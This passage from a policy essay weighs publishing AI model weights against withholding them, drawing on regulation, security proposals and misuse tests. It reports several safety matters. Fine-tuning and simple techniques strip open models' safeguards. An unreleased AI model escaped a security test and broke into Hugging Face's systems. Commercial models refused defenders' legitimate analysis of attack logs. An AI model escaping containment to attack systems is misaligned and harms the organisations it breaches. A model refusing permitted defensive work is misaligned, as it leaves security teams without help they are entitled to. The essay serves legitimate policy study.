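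This plan relied on closed models staying ahead and on officials being able to test them. NTIA admitted that the government did not yet have the capacity to monitor and respond to many of the risks. It also recommended that the government require audits of some closed models where the law allowed, so the plan could have led to more scrutiny of labs like OpenAI without restricting open weights.

### The ENFORCE Act and California's SB 1047

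In May 2024 Michael McCaul, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, and colleagues from both parties introduced the ENFORCE Act. It would have given the Commerce Department clearer authority to require licenses for exporting AI systems and to stop Americans from helping foreigners build dangerous ones. The department could have used that authority to write rules making labs keep their weights secret, possibly including those of open models, though the bill itself did not require this. The committee approved the bill 43 to 3, but the full House never voted on it, and it lapsed when that Congress ended.

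California came closer to regulating releases directly. SB 1047, introduced by State Senator Scott Wiener in February 2024, covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million to train. The developer would have had to write a safety plan, hire an outside auditor, be able to shut the model down, and take "reasonable care" to avoid critical harms, such as mass deaths or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack. The state could have sued a developer whose failure to do so led to such harm.

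After complaints that no developer could shut down downloaded copies of an open-weight model, Wiener limited the shutdown requirement to copies under the developer's control. He also made anyone who spent more than $10 million on fine-tuning a covered model responsible for the new version. But a lab that published weights would still have had to consider what others could do with them after fine-tuning that cost less. A lab that sold access could have met the same standard by blocking dangerous requests, so the bill would have been harder for Meta to comply with than for OpenAI, even though its rules were the same for open and closed models.

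Meta opposed the bill and said it would discourage open releases. Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator, a firm that funds young startups, campaigned against it. OpenAI also opposed the bill, although it might have gained from a law that burdened its open competitors. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to Wiener that August that the federal government should regulate these risks and that a state law could drive engineers out of California. Anthropic asked for changes and got many of them. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Elon Musk, whose company xAI the bill would have covered, supported it.

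In October 2023 Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, made a common accusation against the labs when he said that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic were lobbying for rules that would end open AI development. Altman had given some grounds for this in May by proposing a license for the most capable models, though he also said he did not want to burden open-source developers. OpenAI later opposed SB 1047, which would have been a good opportunity to suppress open models if that had been its main aim. But the bill would also have imposed costs on OpenAI, so its opposition doesn't prove that it had no such wish.

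Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. He objected that it singled out the largest and most expensive models, even though smaller ones could be just as dangerous, and that it applied whether or not anyone was using a model in a risky setting. NTIA had raised a similar objection to size limits two months earlier.

### The argument about foreign theft

Officials and labs agreed more readily that developers should protect the weights they chose to withhold. The most detailed plan came from RAND, a research institute that often advises the US government. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Sella Nevo and colleagues identified 38 ways to steal weights, from hacking the servers to bribing employees. They also defined five security levels, each based on the strongest attacker it should stop.

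| Security level | Attackers it should stop | Rough limit of their resources |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| 2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal gangs and disloyal employees | Ten people, several months, $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state agencies in routine operations | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
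| 5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

As first steps, Nevo and colleagues recommended fairly ordinary measures: keeping fewer copies of the weights, giving fewer people access to them, and limiting how fast data can leave the computers that hold them. They thought no lab could yet reach level 5, and that reaching it would require help from national security agencies. The levels help a lab that has decided to protect a model, but they don't show which models are dangerous enough to need protection.

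In June 2024, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness*, a long essay predicting that AI systems could do the work of AI researchers by about 2027 and that the country with the best systems would gain a decisive military advantage. OpenAI had fired him that April. He said this was partly because he had sent the board a memo about weak security, while OpenAI said his security concerns were not the reason.

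Aschenbrenner thought methods needed protection even sooner than weights, because the weights of a 2024 model would be outdated by 2027, but the training techniques would help China build its own later models. He estimated that a few years of secret techniques could be worth as much as a computing cluster ten to a hundred times larger. He wanted labs to vet their staff, have them work in secure buildings, and eventually develop the most advanced AI in a government-led project.

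His historical example was the physicist Leo Szilard, who in 1940 persuaded Enrico Fermi not to publish a measurement showing that graphite could work in a nuclear reactor. German scientists measured impure graphite, thought it unsuitable, and chose heavy water, which was scarce. Historians disagree about how much this mistake delayed the German program. Szilard's secrecy also protected one crucial number, whereas AI labs get much of their progress from many small improvements that other researchers may find for themselves.

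There was some evidence of poor security. In March 2024 prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, with stealing hundreds of files about the company's AI computing systems while secretly working with Chinese companies. In July the New York Times reported that a hacker had broken into OpenAI's internal discussion forum in early 2023 and taken details of the company's technology. OpenAI did not tell the FBI, because it believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. Both cases involved the kind of technical information that worried Aschenbrenner, though neither involved stolen weights.

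Zuckerberg used the threat of espionage to argue for open models. In an essay published with Llama 3.1 in July 2024, he wrote that most technology companies could not stop a determined state from stealing a model. If American labs closed their models, he argued, China would probably get them anyway, while American startups and universities would not. This is a good argument against relying on closed models to keep China behind, but a weaker one against the security measures RAND proposed, which were meant to make theft harder. He also had a commercial reason to want free models, because Meta earned its money from advertising and did not want to depend on a rival's AI.

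The stricter measures also hamper research. American labs employ many foreign scientists, who might fail a security check or refuse to undergo one. Researchers who can't discuss their work with colleagues repeat each other's mistakes, and outsiders can't check the safety of methods they never see. And if governments start treating AI as an arms race, labs may cut their safety testing to stay ahead. Aschenbrenner replied that a secure lead would give the United States time to be careful, because it could slow down at a dangerous stage without losing its lead. His argument depends on whether a country with a lead would choose to slow down.

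OpenAI supported at least the more moderate part of this argument. In a July 2024 article in The Washington Post, Altman called for better protection of model weights and training data against hackers to keep the United States and its allies ahead. OpenAI was asking officials to help it protect secrets that it already had commercial reasons to keep.

### The export rule of January 2025

In its last days, the Biden administration responded to the concern about theft with regulation. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), best known for limiting AI chip sales abroad, added the first US export control on model weights. It applied to closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers would need a license to send such weights to any other country, and the bureau would normally refuse it, according to Trade Compliance Resource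 Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025).

According to AGORA's copy of the regulation, *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), companies based in the United States or a listed group of allied countries could receive the weights without a license if they stored them in a facility that met certain security standards. They could not store the weights in Macau or in countries under a US arms embargo, such as China. The control also covered weights that foreign companies produced abroad in data centers with advanced American chips.

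The rule exempted open weights. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) stated that the rule did not "in any way inhibit" their publication. US export regulations do not normally cover published technology, so a lab needed a license to send its weights privately to a partner in Brazil but not to put the same weights on the internet for everyone.

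The threshold could also rise. According to the National Law Review, the rule did not control a closed model that took fewer operations to train than the most advanced published one. Meta's largest open model at the time, Llama 3.1 405B, had taken about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, so the threshold remained 10²⁶. If Meta had then published a model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, a competitor could have exported a closed model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ without a license. Restricting the closed model would have achieved little, because China could have downloaded one trained with more computing power.

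This reasoning is consistent, but it relied on open models staying behind closed ones. The rule also gave labs no reason to close a model. A lab could even avoid the license requirement by publishing the weights, although few would have given up the revenue from a leading model just to avoid paperwork. Labs could also still serve foreign customers through an API, since this didn't transfer the weights. In June 2026 the Commerce Department went further by controlling access to the models themselves, which Mayer Brown (2026) called a novel use of its export powers.

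Companies had until May 15, 2025 to comply with most of the rule, but two days before that deadline the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. The rule was still legally in effect a year later, according to GAO's *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026), a decision by Congress's audit office, although many people had taken the announcement as a repeal. The Commerce Department withdrew the rule on November 19, 2026, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which states that the department had never enforced it. The withdrawal also removed the special export category for model weights, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

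### Marc Andreessen's account of private pressure

Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz, says that Biden officials were much more hostile to open AI development in private than in public. He and his partner Ben Horowitz met officials in Washington in May 2024. In a December 2024 interview with the journalist Bari Weiss, Andreessen said the officials had told them not to fund AI startups, because two or three large companies would develop AI under close government control.

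Andreessen said he objected that the government could not lock down AI when universities everywhere were teaching the mathematics behind it. By his account, the officials replied that the government had classified whole areas of physics during the Cold War and could do the same to that mathematics if it had to. He called the meetings "absolutely horrifying" and said they helped persuade him to support Trump.

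The journalist Ezra Klein asked Ben Buchanan, Biden's special adviser on AI, about this in March 2025. Buchanan said he had met Andreessen once and that Andreessen had raised concerns about startups and competition. He did not describe what he himself had said about secrecy. He cited the administration's record, including the 2023 executive order's section on promoting competition, as evidence that it wanted many companies to develop AI.

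No public notes or recording of the meeting exist, and no published document proposes classifying the mathematics of AI. Andreessen and Horowitz first told a similar story publicly on their own podcast in July 2024, while explaining their support for Trump, so Andreessen did not invent it after the election. But Horowitz is his business partner, and both had a financial interest in defeating regulation of startups.

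An official could plausibly have mentioned the classification of nuclear physics, since the government did classify much of that research. But a remark about what the government could do in an emergency is far from a plan to do it, and the administration's published decisions went the other way. Two months after the meeting, NTIA advised against restricting open weights, and the January 2025 rule exempted them. In October 2024, Biden also signed a national security memorandum directing intelligence agencies to help AI developers protect themselves from foreign spies. The memorandum has a classified annex, so the public record is incomplete.

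Even if Andreessen's account is accurate, it describes pressure on investors and startups, and his firm responded by backing Trump. The meeting cannot explain why OpenAI withheld GPT-4's weights and technical details, because OpenAI had done so 14 months earlier.

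## The case for and against open weights, and what tests have shown

In 2024 the Commerce Department advised against restricting open weights because it had too little evidence that they added to existing dangers. The best open-weight models have since become far more capable, while the arguments for and against releasing them have changed less. Researchers have also tested how much several models could help hackers or people trying to make biological weapons.

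### Arguments for keeping weights closed

A developer can't take back published weights, so it has to judge before release what people might do with the model for years afterward. Safety tests are of limited help with this. Zhang quotes David Krueger, a professor at the AI institute Mila, who told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". The same month, Anthropic said it could not confidently rule out that its Claude Opus 4.6 model would help a state with moderate resources develop weapons of mass destruction. Because that model is closed, Anthropic can still tighten its filters.

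Özcan and colleagues therefore want developers to publish an advanced model only when they have credible evidence that they can keep its risks low. But if Krueger is right, developers may never have such evidence, and a strict version of this rule would amount to a ban. Supporters of openness would put the burden of proof on those who want restrictions. They can also point out that most models are harmless and that even a dangerous one goes out of date. Attackers have little reason to use an old model once a better one is free, so the permanence of a release matters most for the first model that makes a dangerous ability freely available.

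The second argument is that users can remove an open-weight model's safeguards by fine-tuning it. In a November 2026 report, the House Homeland Security Committee and the House committee on China put the cost of removing a leading Chinese model's safeguards at a few thousand dollars of computing. Özcan and colleagues cite research in which harmless fine-tuning unintentionally weakened a model's safety training, often without standard tests detecting the change.

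Developers can make open models harder to fine-tune for harmful uses by leaving dangerous material out of the training data. Bengio and colleagues report that this filtering can resist harmful fine-tuning ten times as well as defenses added after training, although it may make the model less useful. It probably works better for biology than for hacking, because a model that can repair software has learned much of what it would need to attack software. Even removable safeguards may stop people who lack the skill or patience to remove them.

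Closed models also let developers see misuse. In September 2025 Anthropic detected hackers it linked to the Chinese state using its coding agent against about thirty organizations. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that the AI did an estimated 80–90% of the tactical work. If the hackers had run an open-weight model on their own computers, no provider would have been watching. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) made this point about GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Zhipu (known abroad as Z.ai) published in June 2026.

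However, monitoring did not stop the hackers from breaking into a few of their targets. It also requires providers to examine the requests of honest customers, some of whom have good reasons to keep their requests private.

One argument against open weights is that rival states can download them too, so an American lab that publishes a model well ahead of China's gives up that lead. But withholding weights does not stop distillation, in which developers train a model on another model's outputs. The House committee says federal investigators found that major Chinese developers had collected the outputs of American models using fraudulent accounts and proxy networks, which disguise where requests come from. Chinese labs also now publish the most capable open-weight models, and an American lab that published a model no better than theirs would give China little. The argument therefore applies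 mainly to models that are clearly ahead.

### Arguments for publishing weights

Open-weight models are cheap to use. Björkegren cites two studies that found prices 70–90% lower than for closed models of equal ability. Any company with suitable hardware can offer a downloaded model as a service, so competition pushes its price toward the cost of computing. But the developer still has to pay for training. According to the House committee, leading Chinese developers are losing a lot of money while receiving support from state funds and subsidized computing, and some new licenses require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms. Some of the current savings may therefore be a subsidy that will end.

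Open weights also let researchers examine the calculation that produced a model's answers and test how well its safeguards survive fine-tuning, whereas with a closed model they can usually study only the answers. The developer can't change or retire an open model that researchers have downloaded during an experiment. A lab could give selected researchers private access to its weights, but it would then be choosing who scrutinizes its model. But attackers can study open weights too, and Bengio and colleagues note that the weaknesses attackers find may also be exploitable in similar closed models.

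A third benefit is that users control their own tools. A hospital can run an open-weight model on its own computers without sending patient records to another company. The need for this control became more obvious in June 2026, when a US export order led Anthropic to withdraw two models worldwide, and businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning. Woodward and Rogoyski advise governments that depend on foreign AI to keep open-weight models as a hedge.

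Open weights are a hedge against dependence on a model's developer only for those who can run the model. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) gives the example of Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI published in July 2026. It has 2.8 trillion weights, and Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips to run it. A small hospital could download the file but would have to rent the hardware, so it would depend on a cloud provider instead.

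Commey also describes a case in which closed models failed to help the people defending a network. In July 2026 an AI agent broke into some of the systems of Hugging Face, the model-hosting site. Its security team wanted AI to analyze more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker, but the commercial models it tried refused because the records contained real attack commands. The team finished the job with GLM-5.2 on its own machines, which also kept the sensitive material in-house. OpenAI later identified the main attacker as one of its own unreleased models, which had escaped from a security test.

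This is a single incident, and Hugging Face did not name the models that had refused. Nobody knows how often such refusals happen. Labs can also give known defenders special access, as Anthropic did with its restricted model Mythos Preview. The recipients found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software, according to Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). That arrangement favors large organizations that a lab already trusts. Open weights are available to everyone else, including attackers, who can get in through any single weakness that defenders miss.

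Finally, open weights could reduce the power of a few companies and the governments that regulate them. The United States and China control about 90% of the computing power used for the most advanced AI, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. Published weights let other countries use a model and adapt it to their languages, but don't give them the computing power to train the next one. Countries that use open weights to avoid depending on American labs might also end up relying on Chinese ones.

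Commey points out that a lab's own choice about releasing its weights is a poor guide to the public interest. A lab that sells access profits from withholding them whether or not this makes anyone safer. A company that profits from free models, perhaps because they undercut a rival, may release weights too readily, since other people suffer most of the harm from misuse.

### Marginal risk and the choice of baseline

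In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argued that the case for restricting open models should rest on marginal risk, the harm a release adds to what is already possible. Under their method, analysts name a specific threat, describe its current severity and the existing defenses, look for evidence of added harm, consider how easily society could adapt, and state their assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues found that existing studies rarely did all of this and that there was too little research to determine the marginal risk for most kinds of misuse.

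The answer depends on what the analyst counts as already available. One example is GLM-5.3, which Zhipu announced in August 2026. ExploitBench, a Carnegie Mellon University test, measures how far a model can get in turning a known software flaw into a working attack. The journalists Baptista and Chen reported that, according to Zhipu, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4%, against 78.0% for Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5. UK AISI / CAISI (2026), a joint assessment by the UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart CAISI, reported scores of 24% for the earlier GLM-5.2 and 32% for Kimi K3.

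| Baseline for GLM-5.3 | Baseline's score | Difference in GLM-5.3's favor |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model in June 2026 | 24% | 30 points |
| Kimi K3, an open-weight model published in July | 32% | 22 points |
| Mythos 5, a closed model for vetted organizations | 78% | None |

These comparisons are rough because Zhipu and the two institutes tested the models separately. Still, GLM-5.3 seems to add nothing when compared with the best model in existence, but it seems a large jump over what the public could already download. The second comparison is more relevant to ordinary criminals, who can't get Mythos 5. The right baseline for a government with a strong model of its own is that model, and for an amateur trying to do laboratory work it might be an internet search.

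The baseline also moves as new models are released. If each of ten successive open-weight models scores three points higher than the last, each adds little to what was already available, but together they add 30 points. Bengio and colleagues warn that small increases in risk can build up this way. Measuring against a fixed baseline, such as the tools available in 2022, would show the total but would also count the first nine developers' gains against the tenth. Regulators could track the total against a fixed baseline and judge each release against the current one, though they would still have to decide how much total risk to accept.

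### When withholding weights helps

Commey models part of this debate mathematically. He assumes a lab has an AI model useful for both attack and defense, and compares keeping it behind a service with publishing its weights, safeguards included. If the lab withholds the weights, sophisticated attackers, such as states and large criminal groups, will eventually steal them, train their own model or download someone else's. Defenders will also get a substitute eventually, perhaps more slowly. Withholding therefore delays both groups, and it can backfire if it delays defenders more.

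The main variables are below. The values are Commey's illustrative assumptions, with a few combined to shorten the formula.

| Variable | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| λS | Rate at which sophisticated attackers get a substitute if the lab withholds | 0.95 a year, or 1.05 years on average |
| λD | The same rate for defenders | 0.70 a year, or 1.43 years on average |
| ρ | Discount rate, which makes later effects count for less | 0.35 a year |
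| q | Ability the model gives sophisticated attackers | 1.10 |
| dC and dO | Ability it gives defenders if closed and if open | 1.05 and 1.50 |
| f | Share of defensive value lost because safeguards obstruct honest users | 0.13 |
| m | Yearly harm from additional opportunistic attackers if open | 0.21 |
| b | Other yearly benefits of openness, such as privacy and competition | 0.26 |
| I | One-time loss because nobody can recall the weights | 0.38 |
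| α and β | Harm from one unit of attacking ability, and harm prevented by one unit of defensive ability | Both 1 in this example |

Defenders gain more ability from an open model (1.50) because more of them can use it and they cover more kinds of software. Opportunistic attackers are people who would use a model that was easy to get but would not look for a substitute.

For each group, the fraction F = λ / (λ + ρ) gives the share of the future, after discounting, in which it would have a substitute even if the lab withheld the weights. It is 0.95 / 1.30 = 0.73 for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 / 1.05 = 0.67 for defenders. In the simpler, linear version of Commey's model, withholding is better when:

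α × q × (1 − FS) + m + ρ × I > β × [(1 − f) × dO − FD × dC] + b

The left side is the yearly harm from publishing. It is the sum of the harm from sophisticated attackers getting the model sooner (1.10 × 0.27 = 0.30), the additional harm from opportunistic attackers (0.21), and the irreversible loss to society, spread over time (0.13), which comes to 0.64. The right side is the yearly gain, 0.61 from better defense plus 0.26 from other benefits, or 0.87. The gain is larger than the harm, so with these numbers the lab should publish.

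If sophisticated attackers would instead need four years on average to get a substitute, publishing would speed them up much more, and the resulting harm would rise from 0.30 to 0.64. The total harm would be about 0.99, so the lab should withhold. Publishing and withholding are equally good when attackers would need about 2.6 years. More opportunistic misuse could also change the answer, since doubling it would almost cancel the advantage of publishing.

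If a hostile state already has an equally good model, FS is 1 and the first drawback of release disappears. Withholding can then help only by preventing opportunistic misuse and irreversible losses, and it still deprives defenders of a tool.

In his fuller version, Commey assumes that a wide gap between attackers and defenders does disproportionate damage. With his illustrative values, the best policy is to give selected defenders the model first and publish it with safeguards about 1.7 years later, though this does only slightly better than publishing immediately. A head start can also do very little good. If defenders take two years on average to put protections in place and attackers take three months to find a substitute, a one-year head start gives a typical defender only an 11% chance of being protected before the attackers catch up.

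He then tried 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Keeping the model closed was best in 18% of them, and in 32% when he allowed a wider range of values. These are shares of the cases he chose, so they don't give the probability that a real lab should withhold a model.

The calculation also needs six inputs that nobody has measured. The first two are how long sophisticated attackers and ordinary defenders would each take to get a substitute. The third is how quickly defenders turn access to a model into working protection. The other three are how much harm newly enabled opportunistic attackers would do, how much extra defensive work wider access would produce, and how often closed models block legitimate security work. Published tests mostly measure a model's ability, which is only a starting point for estimating any of these.

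### Tests of biological misuse

Before OpenAI published its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, Eric Wallace and colleagues at the company tried to find out how dangerous someone else could make them (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). They acted as a skilled attacker with plenty of computing power and fine-tuned the larger model, gpt-oss-120b. To make it more capable in biology, they trained it on questions about biological threats and let it browse the web. To make it better at hacking, they trained it on security puzzles.

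The altered versions did not reach OpenAI's "High" risk level in either field, and they generally did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model, though the gap in biology was sometimes very small. Zhang reports that gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below o3 on a test of practical laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting, and that the leading Chinese open-weight models did about as well. The best models came within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts.

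OpenAI concluded that releasing gpt-oss would add at most a little to what existing open-weight models could do in biology. That conclusion relied on Chinese labs having already published models of similar ability. If there had been no other open-weight models, the release would have looked far more significant. OpenAI also set the risk threshold and ran the tests for a product it wanted to release, although it tried to make the model dangerous, which was a more demanding check than testing it unaltered.

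High scores on written questions do not show that a model can help an untrained person in a laboratory. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026), Hong and colleagues randomly divided 153 novices into two groups and asked them to carry out biology tasks in a laboratory. One group could use only the internet, while the other could also use AI models from mid-2025. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core set of tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet group, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

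The trial is good evidence that the models of that time did not turn novices into competent laboratory workers, but weaker evidence that they gave no help at all. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, and the combined estimate was that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62 times, so the models might have lowered the success rate by about a quarter or more than doubled it. Models have improved a great deal since, and the trial did not test whether AI helps people who already have laboratory training.

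### Tests of hacking ability

The evidence on hacking is more recent and points to a larger danger. In July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 before Moonshot released its weights. On ExploitBench, which uses 41 known flaws in part of the Chrome web browser, Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 but never achieved the most serious result, running an attacker's own program on the target. The most capable closed models did so for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

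The institutes also had the models attack a simulated company network with about 20 computers. The full attack had 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours.

| Model | Average step reached, out of 32 | Complete attacks in 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 11 | Not given in the assessment |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 1 |
| Most capable US closed models | 28.5 | 6 and 7 for the best two |

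Kimi K3 completed the simulated attack once, which suggests that it could break into a small, poorly protected company by itself if someone gave it initial access to the network. A well-protected company would be harder to break into. The simulated network had no staff or software trying to stop the attack, and the test did not penalize the models for actions that would have set off alarms.

The testers turned off the American models' system-level safeguards to measure their full ability. Kimi K3 ran with its own safeguards but still attempted the attacks. The results therefore show that the closed models were much more capable, but not that a criminal would find them more useful. A criminal with only public access to a closed model would face the safeguards that the testers turned off, and might get more help from Kimi K3 even though it is the weaker model.

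GLM-5.3 followed a month later. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Zhipu considered the model so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that the company delayed releasing the weights by two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards. DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reported that Zhipu then published the weights under a permissive license. With 320 billion weights, GLM-5.3 is about a ninth the size of Kimi K3, so it needs much less hardware.

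In September CAISI judged GLM-5.3 more capable at hacking than any other open-weight model. Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic reported that it could build complete attacks by itself, as Mythos Preview could. They also found that simple techniques got around its safeguards in 64–100% of their simulated tests but failed against Anthropic's protected models. Anthropic sells closed models that compete with Zhipu's, so it had an interest in this result. CAISI's assessment and Zhipu's own warning support the claim about GLM-5.3's ability. Only Anthropic has reported the bypass rates, though the UK institute had also found that safeguards barely hindered its tests of earlier open-weight models.

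The security company Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 multi-stage attack scenarios. The model completed 3 of them at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). It still trailed the leading models, and in separate tests it repeatedly ignored instructions. An attacker who can try many targets may not mind a low success rate, since each failure does them little harm.

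Real attacks are harder to interpret. The House committee cites public reports that an attacker who broke into several large South Korean financial institutions in September and October 2026 used an open-source hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. If so, open weights have already contributed to serious harm. But hackers carried out a similar campaign in 2025 with a closed model, and nobody has shown that the Korean attacker would have failed without DeepSeek.

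### How far open models trail closed ones

Researchers usually measure the gap by finding an older closed model that does about as well as a new open-weight one and counting the months between their releases. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* did this in July 2026 with 70 short security tasks and several simulated networks. GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from four months earlier on the short tasks and one from almost seven months earlier on the networks. In 2025 the institute had measured gaps of six to ten months. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 separately and got similar results (CAISI 2026).

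| Estimate | Ability measured | Open models' lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2024, cited by Özcan and colleagues | Various tasks | 5–22 months |
| Bengio and colleagues, February 2026 | General benchmarks | Less than a year |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General ability of GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Hacking ability of GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking ability of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4–7 months |

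AISI cautioned that its estimate did not show whether open-weight models would match the large jump in hacking ability that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made in April. If Fasano and colleagues are right about GLM-5.3, an open-weight model matched at least part of that jump within about five months. The estimates also leave out models that labs use internally but haven't released, so open-weight models may be further behind the most capable systems than the table suggests.

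Open-weight models are cheaper to run. AISI estimated that a long attempt on a simulated network cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus models, compared with $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model didn't get as far as Opus, but an attacker could run it about 70 times for the price of one Opus attempt. AISI based these estimates on advertised prices and did not use the developers' own services for the open-weight models, so the actual costs may have differed.

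As the gap between closed and open models narrows, the Commerce Department's 2024 plan to use closed models as an early warning becomes less practical. Four months is little time to find and fix flaws in the software of every hospital and power company, let alone agree on new rules. The argument that an American lab must withhold its weights to stay ahead of China also weakens, except for models still well ahead of anything China has published.

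Some arguments for openness are also weaker now. Its supporters can no longer say that open-weight models are too far behind to be dangerous. Several near-frontier models are already free, so one more release does less to lower prices or reduce a few companies' control over AI, unless customers have reason to distrust the models already available.

The arguments about irreversibility, safeguards and monitoring depend on how much damage an open-weight model can do, not on how far it trails closed models. That potential damage has grown. Most of the marginal risk now comes from the first developer to publish a model at a new level of ability. Later releases of similar models add much less, which gives each lab an incentive to let another go first.

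## 2025, DeepSeek and official support for open models

On January 20, 2025, the day President Trump returned to office, the Chinese company DeepSeek published its model R1 for free and explained how it had made it. DeepSeek described R1 as performing on par with OpenAI's o1. Both are reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. OpenAI had previewed o1 four months earlier. It sold o1 as a closed service, hid the model's full working from users, and disclosed little about the training.

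### What DeepSeek published

DeepSeek (2025) released R1's weights under the MIT license, which lets anyone use, alter and sell the licensed material. It also let customers train their own models on R1's answers, whereas OpenAI's terms forbid using its models' answers to develop competing ones. DeepSeek had already distilled R1 into six smaller models by training open-weight models from Alibaba and Meta on R1's answers, and it published those too.

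The method was at least as useful to competitors as the weights. In DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company's researchers explained that they had started with an ordinary language model and set it problems with checkable answers, mostly in mathematics and programming. The model tried each problem 16 times. A simple program gave each attempt a reward, r, mainly for a correct final answer, and compared it with the rest of the group:

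advantage = (r − group average) / group standard deviation

If 4 of the 16 attempts are correct and score 1 while the rest score 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct attempt then has an advantage of about +1.7, and each wrong one about −0.6. The training program adjusts the weights to make attempts with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely, so nobody has to write worked solutions or grade the reasoning.

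According to the revised paper, the model's score on a difficult American school mathematics contest rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during this training. The model also learned to write longer solutions and check its own work. But it sometimes mixed English and Chinese, so DeepSeek added thousands of readable examples and further rounds of training to produce R1.

DeepSeek did not publish everything. *DeepSeek R1*, an entry in the OSAI Index, a catalog that rates models' openness, lists the data for the first stage of training as unspecified. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (Grogan, 2026) gives R1's reported training cost as under $6 million, but DeepSeek's figure was for the final training run of the underlying model, V3, and excluded salaries, earlier research and failed experiments.

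### The reaction at OpenAI and in Washington

Within a week, DeepSeek's app had overtaken ChatGPT as the most downloaded free app in Apple's store, according to VICE's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Says They’ve ‘Been on the Wrong Side’*. Futurism's *For Altman's Eyes Only* reported that technology companies lost about $1 trillion in market value.

During a Reddit question-and-answer session on January 31, a user asked Sam Altman whether OpenAI would consider releasing model weights. Altman replied that OpenAI was discussing it and that he personally thought "we have been on the wrong side of history here", as reproduced by Willison (2025). He added that "not everyone at OpenAI shares this view" and that it was not the company's highest priority. Less than two years earlier, Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, had called the company's original openness a mistake, but he had left by the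 time Altman replied.

In the same session, Altman said OpenAI would build better models but "maintain less of a lead than we did in previous years", according to Thurrott's *Sam Altman Discusses DeepSeek and its Impact on OpenAI*. Secrecy is less valuable to a lab with a smaller lead, because customers may be able to download a model almost as good.

R1 strengthened both sides of the argument in Washington. Trump called it a "wake-up call" for American industry. Senator Josh Hawley, who had criticized Meta over the LLaMA leak, introduced a bill to ban imports of Chinese AI technology, which might have covered downloading R1. Congress did not pass the bill. OpenAI said it had signs that DeepSeek had distilled its models. DeepSeek later denied doing so deliberately, but acknowledged that the web pages it used for training contained text written by OpenAI's models.

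Before DeepSeek released R1, officials who opposed open weights could argue that American labs were giving China technology it lacked. Now DeepSeek, a Chinese company, was giving strong models to everyone, including American allies. If American labs kept their models closed, developers in other countries might build on Chinese ones instead. The Commerce Department had already advised against restricting open weights in 2024, so after R1 the government went from tolerating open models to promoting them.

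### What the labs asked of the White House

In February the White House asked the public what to include in a national AI plan. OpenAI answered on March 13 in a submission signed by its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane. Lehane (2025) called the question of open or closed AI "a false choice" and argued that the country needed both. He wrote that making open models readily available to developers in friendly countries would encourage them to build on American technology.

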